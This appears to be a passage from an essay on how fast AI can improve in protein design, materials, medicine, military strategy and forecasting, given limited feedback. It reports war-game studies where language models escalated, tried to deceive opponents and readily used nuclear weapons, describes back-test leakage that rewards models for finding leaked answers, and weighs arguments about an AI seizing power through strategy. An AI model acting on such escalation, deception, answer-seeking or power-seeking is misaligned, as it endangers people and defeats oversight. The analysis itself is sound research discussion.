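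General-purpose AI agents can now run most of this process. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which Anthropic's models chose where on each target to bind, ran specialised design programs and delivered 30 designs at a time. The computing budget was $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for 14 targets at once. Two outside laboratories then tested the designs without knowing how Claude had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15% as the typical share of designs that bind in such campaigns.

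In an earlier open competition for one of the targets, RBX1, 9 of 245 new designs bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best design bound about eleven times more tightly than the competition's winner when a laboratory measured both on the same plate. But none of 90 designs bound to maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip.

In November 2026, OpenAI tried a harder task, reported in its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of the proteins itself, using reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which designs to test. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each of five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program,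 reported 19%, but the comparison is loose because the targets and experiments differed.

The GPT-6 models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. This task is easier than inventing a protein, because the models only have to change a good design without breaking it.

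Claude's campaigns had only one laboratory round, so the models never learned from their failures, though they could have learned a good deal. By the entropy formula Ord uses, a test with a 27% chance of success gives 0.84 bits of information, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance gives about 0.0015. Improving designs that much therefore makes each test hundreds of times as informative. Anthropic has published the results for all 1,320 designs, including the 966 that did not bind, so other developers can train on them.

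### A-Lab and the trouble with judging success automatically

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, makes inorganic materials. Robots mix powders and heat them, then fire X-rays at the product. The X-rays scatter at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged, so a program can compare the pattern with the one expected for the target compound. If the two patterns do not match, the system tries another recipe.

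*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Chemistry World gives a rate of 21 experiments a day, which comes to about 360 experiments, or about six per target.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each result and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection concerns disorder. Suppose a computer predicts a crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms alternate in a regular order. In the furnace, the two may instead mix at random, producing a material chemists have known for years. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, or indistinguishable ones if the atoms have similar numbers of electrons.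 Leeman and colleagues think this happened with two thirds of the claimed successes.

They also criticise looking only for evidence of the new material. A chemist should ask whether known compounds, or a mixture of them, would explain the pattern just as well.

A-Lab's developers responded in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the results. This confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The correction greatly narrows the claim of discovery but supports the claim that A-Lab can usually make the materials it targets. The two sides still disagree about the second claim, since Leeman and colleagues thought most of the products were misidentified.

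People can re-analyse an X-ray pattern years later, but a system in training would by then have learned from any wrong verdicts.

Measuring a property is easier than deciding what a material is. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a laboratory whose robots made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals. For each of six chosen colours, Rainbow searched for crystals that emit a pure colour efficiently, and it then increased production thirtyfold. An instrument can measure the light directly, whether or not anyone has made the crystals before. However, the task is narrower, and *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists limited scope among the main weaknesses of early automated laboratories, along with incompatible equipment and a dependence on rules written by people.

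### Where calculation can replace measurement

Quantum mechanics determines whether a crystal is stable, so chemists can estimate its stability without making it. These estimates take little enough computation that huge numbers of crystals can be screened. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for instance, has predicted 2.2 million new crystals.

Some errors in such calculations are easy to correct. A common approximation makes chemical bonds slightly too weak, which distorts the calculated size of the crystal, and A-Lab's developers adjusted for this before comparing the size with measurements. Disorder is a bigger problem because calculating every random arrangement of atoms takes far more computing power. For a disordered material, the usual calculation may accurately describe an ordered crystal that never forms.

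A stable crystal may also be useless, or impossible to make by any known method. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a finding that researchers had made only about 2% of more than 50,000 crystals proposed by earlier calculations. Nobody may have tried to make many of the others, so the success rate could be much higher. Still, a list of millions of candidates isn't much use until researchers can tell which few hundred to try.

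Calculations are most useful for choosing what to measure. Before Claude's protein campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh tested the design-scoring programs on 3,532 earlier proteins with known laboratory results. The best combination had an average precision of 0.66, where 1 means that every binder ranks above every non-binder and a random order would get roughly 0.1. In the campaigns, Claude used the scores to rank its designs, and 49% of those it ranked first were binders, compared with 27% of all designs.

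Measurements need checks too. One of Claude's targets clumped together and stuck to the sensors in both laboratories. The instruments could not show whether a design had bound, so Anthropic excluded all 120 designs for that target. Laboratories guard against misleading signals by including known binders, which should give a signal, and unrelated proteins, which should not. They can also repeat the test with a different method, as the two laboratories did here.

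### How much time AI can save

Optimists expect that choosing experiments better will eliminate most of the time research takes. Smith and colleagues predict that automated laboratories will increasingly replace traditional lab work within a few years. Others think that biology and the rules for testing medicines set a minimum time that better choices can't shorten. Anthropic itself writes that lab tests of its protein designs still take weeks, and that many obstacles in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

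The protein results strongly support the optimists' view of early research. Researchers now need to test tens of designs instead of tens of thousands, and an agent can do in a day or two the computing work that took specialists weeks or months. But the laboratory round now takes up most of the remaining time, so improving design further would save little time unless it made some rounds unnecessary.

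The same arithmetic applies to developing a medicine from start to finish. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials and approval take eight. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total drops from 12 years to 8.4. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the United States authorised it that December. Testing and production took nearly all of those eleven months, even though governments paid to run stages in parallel.

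Choosing better drugs to test can still help by making more trials succeed. If one drug in ten passes, a company needs ten trials on average for each approval. If AI raised that to one in two, the company would need only two. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same money and patients would produce five times as many medicines. None of the cases here tests whether AI can do this, because binding to a target in a dish is weak evidence that a drug will help a patient.

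For someone seeking power, much therefore depends on whether a short experiment can show the useful result. Light-emitting crystals, industrial enzymes and some battery materials can improve over dozens of rounds a year. Treatments that slow ageing can't improve that quickly unless scientists find an early measurement that reliably predicts lifespan. Rules that protect patients also cause part of the delay in medicine, and someone developing a biological weapon would not follow them. Anthropic cites the danger of biological weapons as a reason for keeping protein design out of the general release of Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models.

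## Military and political strategy: learning where events cannot be repeated

Strategy is one of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list, and it probably has the poorest feedback of the six, because nobody can rerun a war or an election the way a laboratory can rerun an experiment. Parts of it still produce results that a machine could learn from. Thousands of drone attacks in Ukraine succeed or fail every week, and forecasts on almost any subject can be checked against the daily news.

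### Few cases, and one outcome for each

The Correlates of War project, which keeps a standard list of wars, counts 95 between states from 1816 to 2007. A learner that saw only who won would get at most one bit of information from each war, or 95 bits in total. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days.

Suppose one strategy wins 60% of wars and another wins 50%. By the confidence standard that persuasion researchers use, telling the two apart would take about 390 wars with each, roughly eight times as many as the list contains. The wars would also have to be alike, and a strategy that worked against cavalry may be useless against drones. Elections have the same problem. The United States has held 60 presidential elections since 1788, the early ones without parties and the recent ones with campaigns on social media. Negotiations are more common, but governments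 keep many of them secret, and it can take decades to find out whether a treaty holds.

Opponents learn too, so a plan's past success is a poor guide to how well it will work again. After a plan surprises one enemy, other armies soon add it to their training.

Even a clear result shows only what followed from the choice made. In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers debated whether to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba or blockade the island. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Thirty years later Americans learned that Soviet troops in Cuba had also had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. The blockade now looks even wiser than it did at the time, but nobody can go back and see what the air strike would have led to, the way a Go program can return to a position and try the other move.

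### What war games and combat models can test

Combat models use equations in place of the missing wars. One of the oldest, by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, assumes that each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dR/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −rR

R and B are the sizes of the red and blue armies. Each red soldier puts a constant r enemies out of action per day, and each blue soldier puts b out of action. The quantity rR² − bB² then stays the same throughout the battle, so red wins if it is positive and blue wins if it is negative.

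If 1,000 red soldiers meet 800 equally effective blue ones, red wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 soldiers left. Blue wins if its soldiers are more than 1.56 times as effective as red's. An analyst who knows only that this ratio of effectiveness is between 1.3 and 1.8 therefore can't tell from the model who will win.

Engineers can measure some of what goes into these models, such as how often a missile hits its target on a test range or how fast a port unloads ships. It is much harder to measure how long soldiers will keep fighting. In 2021 the Afghan government had some 300,000 soldiers and police on paper against perhaps 75,000 Taliban fighters, but it collapsed within weeks. Half a year later American officials warned that Kyiv might fall to Russia within days, but it held. The first error was to overestimate how long the defenders would fight and the second was to underestimate it, so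 no single correction would have fixed both.

Fitting a model to past battles doesn't solve this. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that Lanchester's equations closely matched American losses on the island of Iwo Jima, but he had estimated the constants from that same battle, and a commander needs them before the fighting starts.

In a war game, people make the decisions for each side, and umpires or a model work out the consequences. Such games are good at uncovering weaknesses. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception, then sank 16 American warships with a sudden mass of missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. The attack showed that the American plan could fail, but not how likely a real enemy was to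 make it fail.

Repeating a game doesn't supply that estimate either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a 2023 study. The invasion failed in most of the games, but that result depends on assumptions that all the games of a given type shared, such as how soon American forces would join.

An AI could play such a game millions of times and become unbeatable at it, as Ataraxos nearly is at Stratego. But its skill would depend on the designers' beliefs about war, including their mistakes. The best use for it may be to look for ways to defeat a plan, as Van Riper did, because officers can then examine whether those ways would work outside the game.

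### Language models as national leaders

Language models learn a good deal about war and diplomacy from human writing, so researchers have put them into war games without further training. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models ran eight nations, each with its own history and identity. The simulated crisis lasted 14 days and began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war.

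All the models escalated at first, whatever the starting situation, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. They built up arms, and some made sudden jumps, as far as nuclear weapons, that the experimenters could not predict. *Managing Escalation* also reports that two simple changes to the set-up reduced escalation substantially without retraining.

Newer models play with more sophistication but no more restraint. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as opposing leaders in nuclear crises, over more than 300 turns. The models reasoned about what the other side believed and tried to deceive it, and all of them readily used nuclear weapons. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the opponent back down. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence.

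Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on much of the general approach but differed on particular actions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the models could be more aggressive and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly.

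None of this shows how good the models are at strategy. The experts are the best available standard, but they have never fought a nuclear war, and comparing a model with them measures only how well it imitates them. The models' aggression is also hard to interpret. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model that treats the exercise as a game to win may behave differently with real missiles. The possibility that it would behave the same way is enough reason not to give it control of them.

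Developers could go further and reward models for winning simulated conflicts. But if a designer makes the simulated enemy back down in 70% of cases because that seems realistic, the model will learn that threats work, regardless of how a real government would respond.

### Planning tools and battlefield data

Armies already use AI for a more modest job. Before an operation, staff officers draw up several courses of action, which set out who moves where and when, and the commander picks one. Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory built COA-GPT (2024) to draft these plans with a language model. The commander enters the mission and a map, the model proposes a plan within seconds, and the commander asks for changes. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a military version of the video game StarCraft II.

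In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, software took about ten seconds to produce ten courses of action, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans were unworkable, for instance because they relied on sensors that the weather would have blinded. A checker can catch such faults, so developers could train a planner to avoid them. The checker could also verify that the aircraft have enough fuel and that no unit has to be in two places at once, but it could not verify the plan's assumptions about where the enemy will be.

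Real fighting provides feedback on small actions, and Ukraine has collected more of it than any country before. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from over 15,000 drone crews, had stored 2 million hours (228 years) of footage since 2022. Developers can use the footage to train drones to recognise camouflaged vehicles, and analysts can use it to compare how often different weapons hit.

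Ukraine has built a reward system for its human drone units. They upload videos of their strikes, officials verify them, and the units earn points that they can exchange for more drones. At one stage a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a killed soldier 6. The government later doubled the figure for soldiers and offered even more for capturing one. An AI could learn from these scores too, because they arrive within days and cover thousands of attacks. But they are only a proxy for success in the war. A unit that holds a village by deterring an attack has no strike to film, and nobody can calculate how much destroying a tank contributes to ending the war on good terms.

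The footage also has gaps. If jamming cuts a drone's video link, the most informative part of the failure may be missing, much as crystal databases leave out failed recipes.

Lessons from the data can go out of date very quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, at first hit its target about 70% of the time in Ukraine. Six weeks later the figure was 6%, because the Russians had learned to jam it. An AI trained on the early results would have recommended a shell that now rarely hit its target, while one retrained every night might have noticed the change within days. Frequent feedback therefore helps a great deal with tactics and equipment, where each side makes many attempts between changes. A summer offensive includes thousands of such attempts but provides only one example of an offensive.

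Timothy Lee argues in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) that military planners always work with incomplete information. They learn which assumptions were wrong only when the battle begins, and more computing power can't replace that discovery. Lee adds that much of the relevant knowledge is in the private files of armies and arms makers, which are unlikely to share it with a hostile AI. An AI that works for one of those armies would have an advantage, because it could use that army's files.

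### Forecasting as practice for politics

Politics has no equivalent of the drone videos, but political forecasts can be checked against events. For example, developers can ask a model how likely a government is to fall by June, and later reward it according to how well that probability matched the outcome.

The reward must make honesty the best policy. A common choice is the Brier score, which is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, a forecast of p gets an average score of

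q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster can't gain by exaggerating or hedging. Scores with this property are called proper. If an event's true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average score of 0.21, while 50% averages 0.25 and 100% averages 0.30. The other term, q(1 − q), is the error that remains for a forecaster who knows only the true probability.

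*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains why reinforcement learning suits forecasting. Forecasting is hard for people, so detailed examples of correct reasoning are scarce, but the reward can be calculated from the outcome alone. The researchers automatically turned daily news into forecasting questions and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them. The training therefore used news written by people but didn't need people to demonstrate how to forecast. On questions from May to August 2025, the model matched much larger commercial models.

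A model learns little from a single outcome, because a 70% forecast may still have been right even if the event doesn't happen. Training on forecasting questions works because the news supplies so many of them. It supplies far fewer about whether an alliance will survive for twenty years, and a question like that asked today won't produce a reward until the 2040s.

### When the answer leaks

Waiting even a few months for each reward is slow, so developers often use questions about past events. They show the model only what was available before the event and ask for a forecast. This method, called back-testing, fails if the model has any information about the outcome.

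The most obvious leak is the model's own memory. Suppose a model was trained on news up to June, and a developer asks it to pretend it is March and forecast whether a minister will resign in April. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs its forecasting agent to rely on the evidence it retrieves and never on memory of how the event turned out. But a model may be unable to separate what it remembers from what it infers. It is safer to use only events that happened after the model's training data ends.

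Searches also leak later information, since a news article from March may carry a list of "latest stories" that the website updated in May. The choice of questions can give away the answer too, because hardly anyone would ask whether a particular bridge will collapse this spring unless they had read that it did.

A small leak of answers can make a large difference when comparing models with people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best people once led the best models by 0.017 Brier points (lower scores are better), and a model from October 2025 scored 0.102. If such a model could look up the answers to one question in six and scored perfectly on those, its average would drop to 0.085, enough to close the 0.017-point gap without any improvement in forecasting.

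Leaks do more harm in training than in testing. A model that finds the answer in a misdated article gets a higher reward than one that reasons carefully, so training teaches the model to look for such articles. That skill is useless for forecasting events that haven't happened yet.

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety presented a forecasting bot as superhuman based on a back-test, and a commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* offered to bet that it would do worse on future events. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats published claims of beating top forecasters as inconclusive, because many of the researchers admit to problems with leakage of later information into their tests. Developers can reduce leakage by limiting searches to a frozen news archive, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* did. The cleanest test is still to record forecasts before anyone knows the answer and score them afterwards.

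### AI forecasters and the best people in late 2026

Metaculus runs such tests. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

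*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all the tournaments with professionals so far. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
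| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means 0.3% less. So the bots went from far behind to level in about a year. These tournaments are too small to show whether the bots are slightly ahead or slightly behind. If the scores vary as much as they did in spring, confirming a lead of 0.26 points would take about 19,000 questions.

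Individual people still do better than individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help, since all 274 together scored −12.08.

Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models that search for news and split each question into smaller ones.

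The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions, and it adjusts for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

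Dominus (2026) also points out in *The Copier Line* that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and that forecasters receive the market's current price. By August, none of the 527 forecasters who had taken part had clearly beaten that price. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came close, but someone could get a similar score by copying the price. Matching the market price on these questions is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

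Bots have done better in open competition. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the Metaculus Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

These results are so far consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. A team of ten professionals and a team of ten bots perform about equally well, and many of the questions concern business or technology instead of geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they don't know how much to allow for small human errors, such as probabilities that are consistently a little too high. In *AI and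 Its Consequences*, critics gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The Metaculus tournaments and ForecastBench don't show that AI has done so.

But the prediction is about a ceiling, and if that ceiling is just above the best people, the bots' scores should soon level off. One more year of progress at the recent rate would put them well past the professionals. Astral Codex Ten puts the odds that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. One reason is that Metaculus professionals beat a forecast of 50% for everything by 0.13 Brier points, while prediction markets on American football beat it by only 0.04, so football's low ceiling doesn't seem to apply to world events.

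Elections, Narayanan and Kapoor's example, show how slowly a single kind of event can settle the matter. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares human forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 16 races. Assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101, where lower is better. About 40% of that difference comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market 43%. The races also weren't independent, because a national swing to the Democrats helped any forecaster who had favored them everywhere. The 16 races may therefore provide little more information than two or three independent ones, and the next Senate elections are two years away.

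### From forecasting to choosing

A government wants to know what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says the first step towards this is a conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

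Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a government sometimes sends troops to a border, mostly when relations are already tense.

| Situation | Share of years | Government sends troops | War if it does | War if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 20% | 80% of the time | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 80% | 10% of the time | 1% | 2% |

Sending troops makes war less likely in both situations. Yet war follows in 20% of the years when the government sends them and in only 4% of the years when it doesn't, because it sends them mainly in tense years. A forecaster trained on the outcomes would learn these two figures and get excellent scores. But a leader who used them to decide whether to send troops would keep the troops at home and have more wars as a result.

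The solution is to make separate forecasts for tense and calm years. Alexander points out that ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. This works only if the conditions include whatever drove the decision. For example, a government may have sent troops because of a spy's report that no forecaster has read.

Researchers cannot check such causal forecasts against reality, because only one of the branches ever happens. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which shows the true effect of that decision. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the world, though nobody has shown this.

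A strategist must also think of the options, whereas a forecaster can compare a blockade with an air strike once somebody has suggested both. If an AI proposes thousands of plans and picks the one with the best forecast, it will tend to pick a plan whose forecast is too optimistic, for the same reason that the top-scoring design among a thousand equally good wings looks better than it is. The enemy makes this worse. A forecast that an attack in the north has a 70% chance of success holds only while the enemy doesn't expect it, and an enemy with a similar AI may well expect it.

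### Barak and Edelman's argument

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that there is a low limit on how good anyone can get at long-range strategy. If they are right, poor feedback hardly matters, because better practice would help little.

They first divide work by how soon someone can judge it. Others can assess a bridge design or a piece of software on its merits as soon as it is finished, but nobody can test a ten-year strategy for a company or a country until someone has carried it out. An AI that seized power would need long-term strategies of this kind.

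Barak and Edelman argue that such an AI would face people who have AI tools for all the short-term work. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The AI firm has an edge only if AI is much better at the chief executive's own job.

The next premise is that long-range strategy runs into the same kind of chaos as long-range weather forecasting, which keeps that edge small. If errors double every two days, a planner who measures the present 1,000 times as accurately gains about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and so sees about 20 days further. In general,

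extra foresight = doubling time × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

Greater intelligence extends foresight a great deal at first, then almost not at all. A millionfold improvement in measurement adds 40 days, but adding a year would take an improvement of about 10⁵⁵-fold, which no instrument could deliver.

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But in the scores they cite from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, members of parliament were 0.7 standard deviations above the average man, heads of companies with at least 250 employees were 0.85 above, and doctors were about 1.2 above.

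Finally, they expect long plans to be hard to learn. If each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a useful reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as does the chance that a simulated run stays accurate. They conclude that AI engineers may well dominate human ones, but that an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

Progress since 2022 supports their first premise, as the most dramatic gains came in mathematics, programming and other work that someone can check. They also doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, but AI has since beaten trained debaters and fundraisers in text.

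The test scores are weak evidence that intelligence matters little to leadership. Companies and voters also choose leaders for charm, energy and connections, and selecting for several qualities at once yields less of each, so leaders' average score would be modest even if intelligence helped every one of them a lot. In the same data, the heads of larger companies score higher than the heads of smaller ones, as we would expect if intelligence helped. The scores also cover only differences among Swedish conscripts, which are smaller than the difference between a conscript and a machine that reads a whole archive in an hour.

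### Speed, coordination and quick correction

The chaos argument limits how far ahead anyone can see, but winning may not require seeing far. In the example, a planner with 20 days of extra foresight can't plan the decade, but a general who could predict the enemy's moves 20 days further ahead than the enemy could predict his would win most campaigns.

A planner can also correct its plan often instead of predicting far ahead. If errors double every two days, they grow by a factor of only 1.4 between daily adjustments, but by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, between monthly ones. The racing drones beat human champions partly by reacting much faster. An AI staff that read every report as it came in and issued new orders within minutes would have a similar advantage over a headquarters that meets each morning. Trucks, ships and tired soldiers limit this advantage, because new orders are useless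 if nobody can carry them out before the next ones arrive.

Coordination is a separate advantage. Ministries, armies and allies lose much of their strength through delay and rivalry, while thousands of copies of one AI could work towards the same goal from the same information, provided that the information was true and reached them. This advantage depends more on management than on brilliant strategy. Much of that management is short-term work that someone can check, so human leaders with AI tools could gain much of the same advantage.

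Some long-term plans also depend little on prediction. A country that builds ten times as many drones as its rival will probably benefit from them in most possible wars, even though nobody can forecast next year's battles. Money, allies and factories are useful in the same way. When Lee asked in an interview about inventions that seem to need long trial and error, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a design that tolerates uncertainty. A strategist can likewise prefer plans that work in many possible futures to a clever plan that works in only one.

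The shortage of cases also handicaps people. A president may face two or three serious crises in a term, with no chance to practise any of them. Generals often fight their first large war at the end of their careers. Both rely on history, advisers and habits formed in smaller matters. An AI can study far more history than any of them, so it could surpass them by making better use of the same poor record, even without good feedback on strategy.

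Neither speed nor quick correction helps, though, when a decision is irreversible. A government that has launched its nuclear missiles cannot call them back, and no state has ever used nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and its dynamics differ from those of other fields.

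## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

An AI that advises a government cannot practise wars, but it could practise mathematics and programming as often as its developers like. If that practice makes it better at reasoning in general, it may not need feedback from domains where feedback is poor. Researchers use "transfer" to mean improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. AlphaZero showed little sign of it, since a network trained on shogi could not play Go well. Language models have a better chance, because the same network handles every task, and a habit like checking a step before relying on it is useful in a military plan as well as in a proof.

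### Two views of what practice teaches

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for transfer in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* They say an AI can learn general patterns of thought from people and then apply them faster and with fewer errors. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue calculated how a game might continue, as its programmers did when they played, but much faster and more accurately.

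They also argue that learning to predict people can teach a model things those people never knew. Suppose a model has read only texts from before 1601 and has to predict the position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe will record in his journal each night. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion. But the model will predict his entries better if it works out how planets move, so training strengthens whatever part of it can do that.

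Yudkowsky and Soares present this as possible in principle, and they note that language models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The example also depends on Brahe's journal, which gives the model a new result for every clear night, and the historical record of wars contains no comparable series of results. Their other example, AlphaGo, learned from human games but had also practised against itself.

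Toby Ord, by contrast, thinks reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, which suggests that they carry over poorly. During pretraining, a model has to predict text on every subject, which pushes it to learn about all of them. A reward for correct proofs creates no such pressure. If Ord is right, developers will have to train superhuman skill one domain at a time, and domains without a checker will gain little from training in the others.

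Both views could be partly right. A model that practises proofs may learn tricks for inequalities, which are useless in diplomacy, but it may also learn to drop an approach that isn't working, which helps almost anywhere. Only experiments can show how much it learns of each kind of skill.

### From mathematics to conversation and back

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in both directions. In each run, they trained a small pretrained model with 4 billion parameters on one of several kinds of practice, using 5,000 prompts and the same learning algorithm. Each run took about three hours on eight graphics chips.

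The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly scientific), or open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. The reward came from either a checker that compared the final answer with the correct one or a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. The reward model scored the whole response without access to the correct answer.

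The table gives scores in per cent. On the two conversation tests, another language model compared each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is roughly the share of comparisons that the tested model won.

| Practice | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
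| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a model on open-ended requests improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. On the hardest competition problems, the model trained on mathematics with a checker did slightly better, solving 14.3% compared with 11.7% for the model trained on conversation. Training on mathematics also improved programming, even though the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming.

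Transfer from mathematics to conversation was weaker. On Arena-Hard, practice with a checker produced 71% of the gain from practising conversation itself, and on AlpacaEval it produced 45%. More practice of the same kind probably would not have closed the gap. Other researchers trained a model on 46 times as many checkable questions, and it scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two tests, about the same as the model that had practised on 5,000 mathematics problems.

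Training on mathematics could also undo some of what a model had learned elsewhere. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on conversation and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Practising mathematics with a checker made no difference on a test of graduate-level science questions, as Ord would expect.

Reinforcement learning may transfer less broadly than pretraining, but in this experiment it transferred much more broadly than imitation. When a model was trained to imitate 5,000 worked solutions in mathematics, its score fell from 71.6 to 65.8 on the mathematics test and from 43.4 to 10.1 on the science questions.

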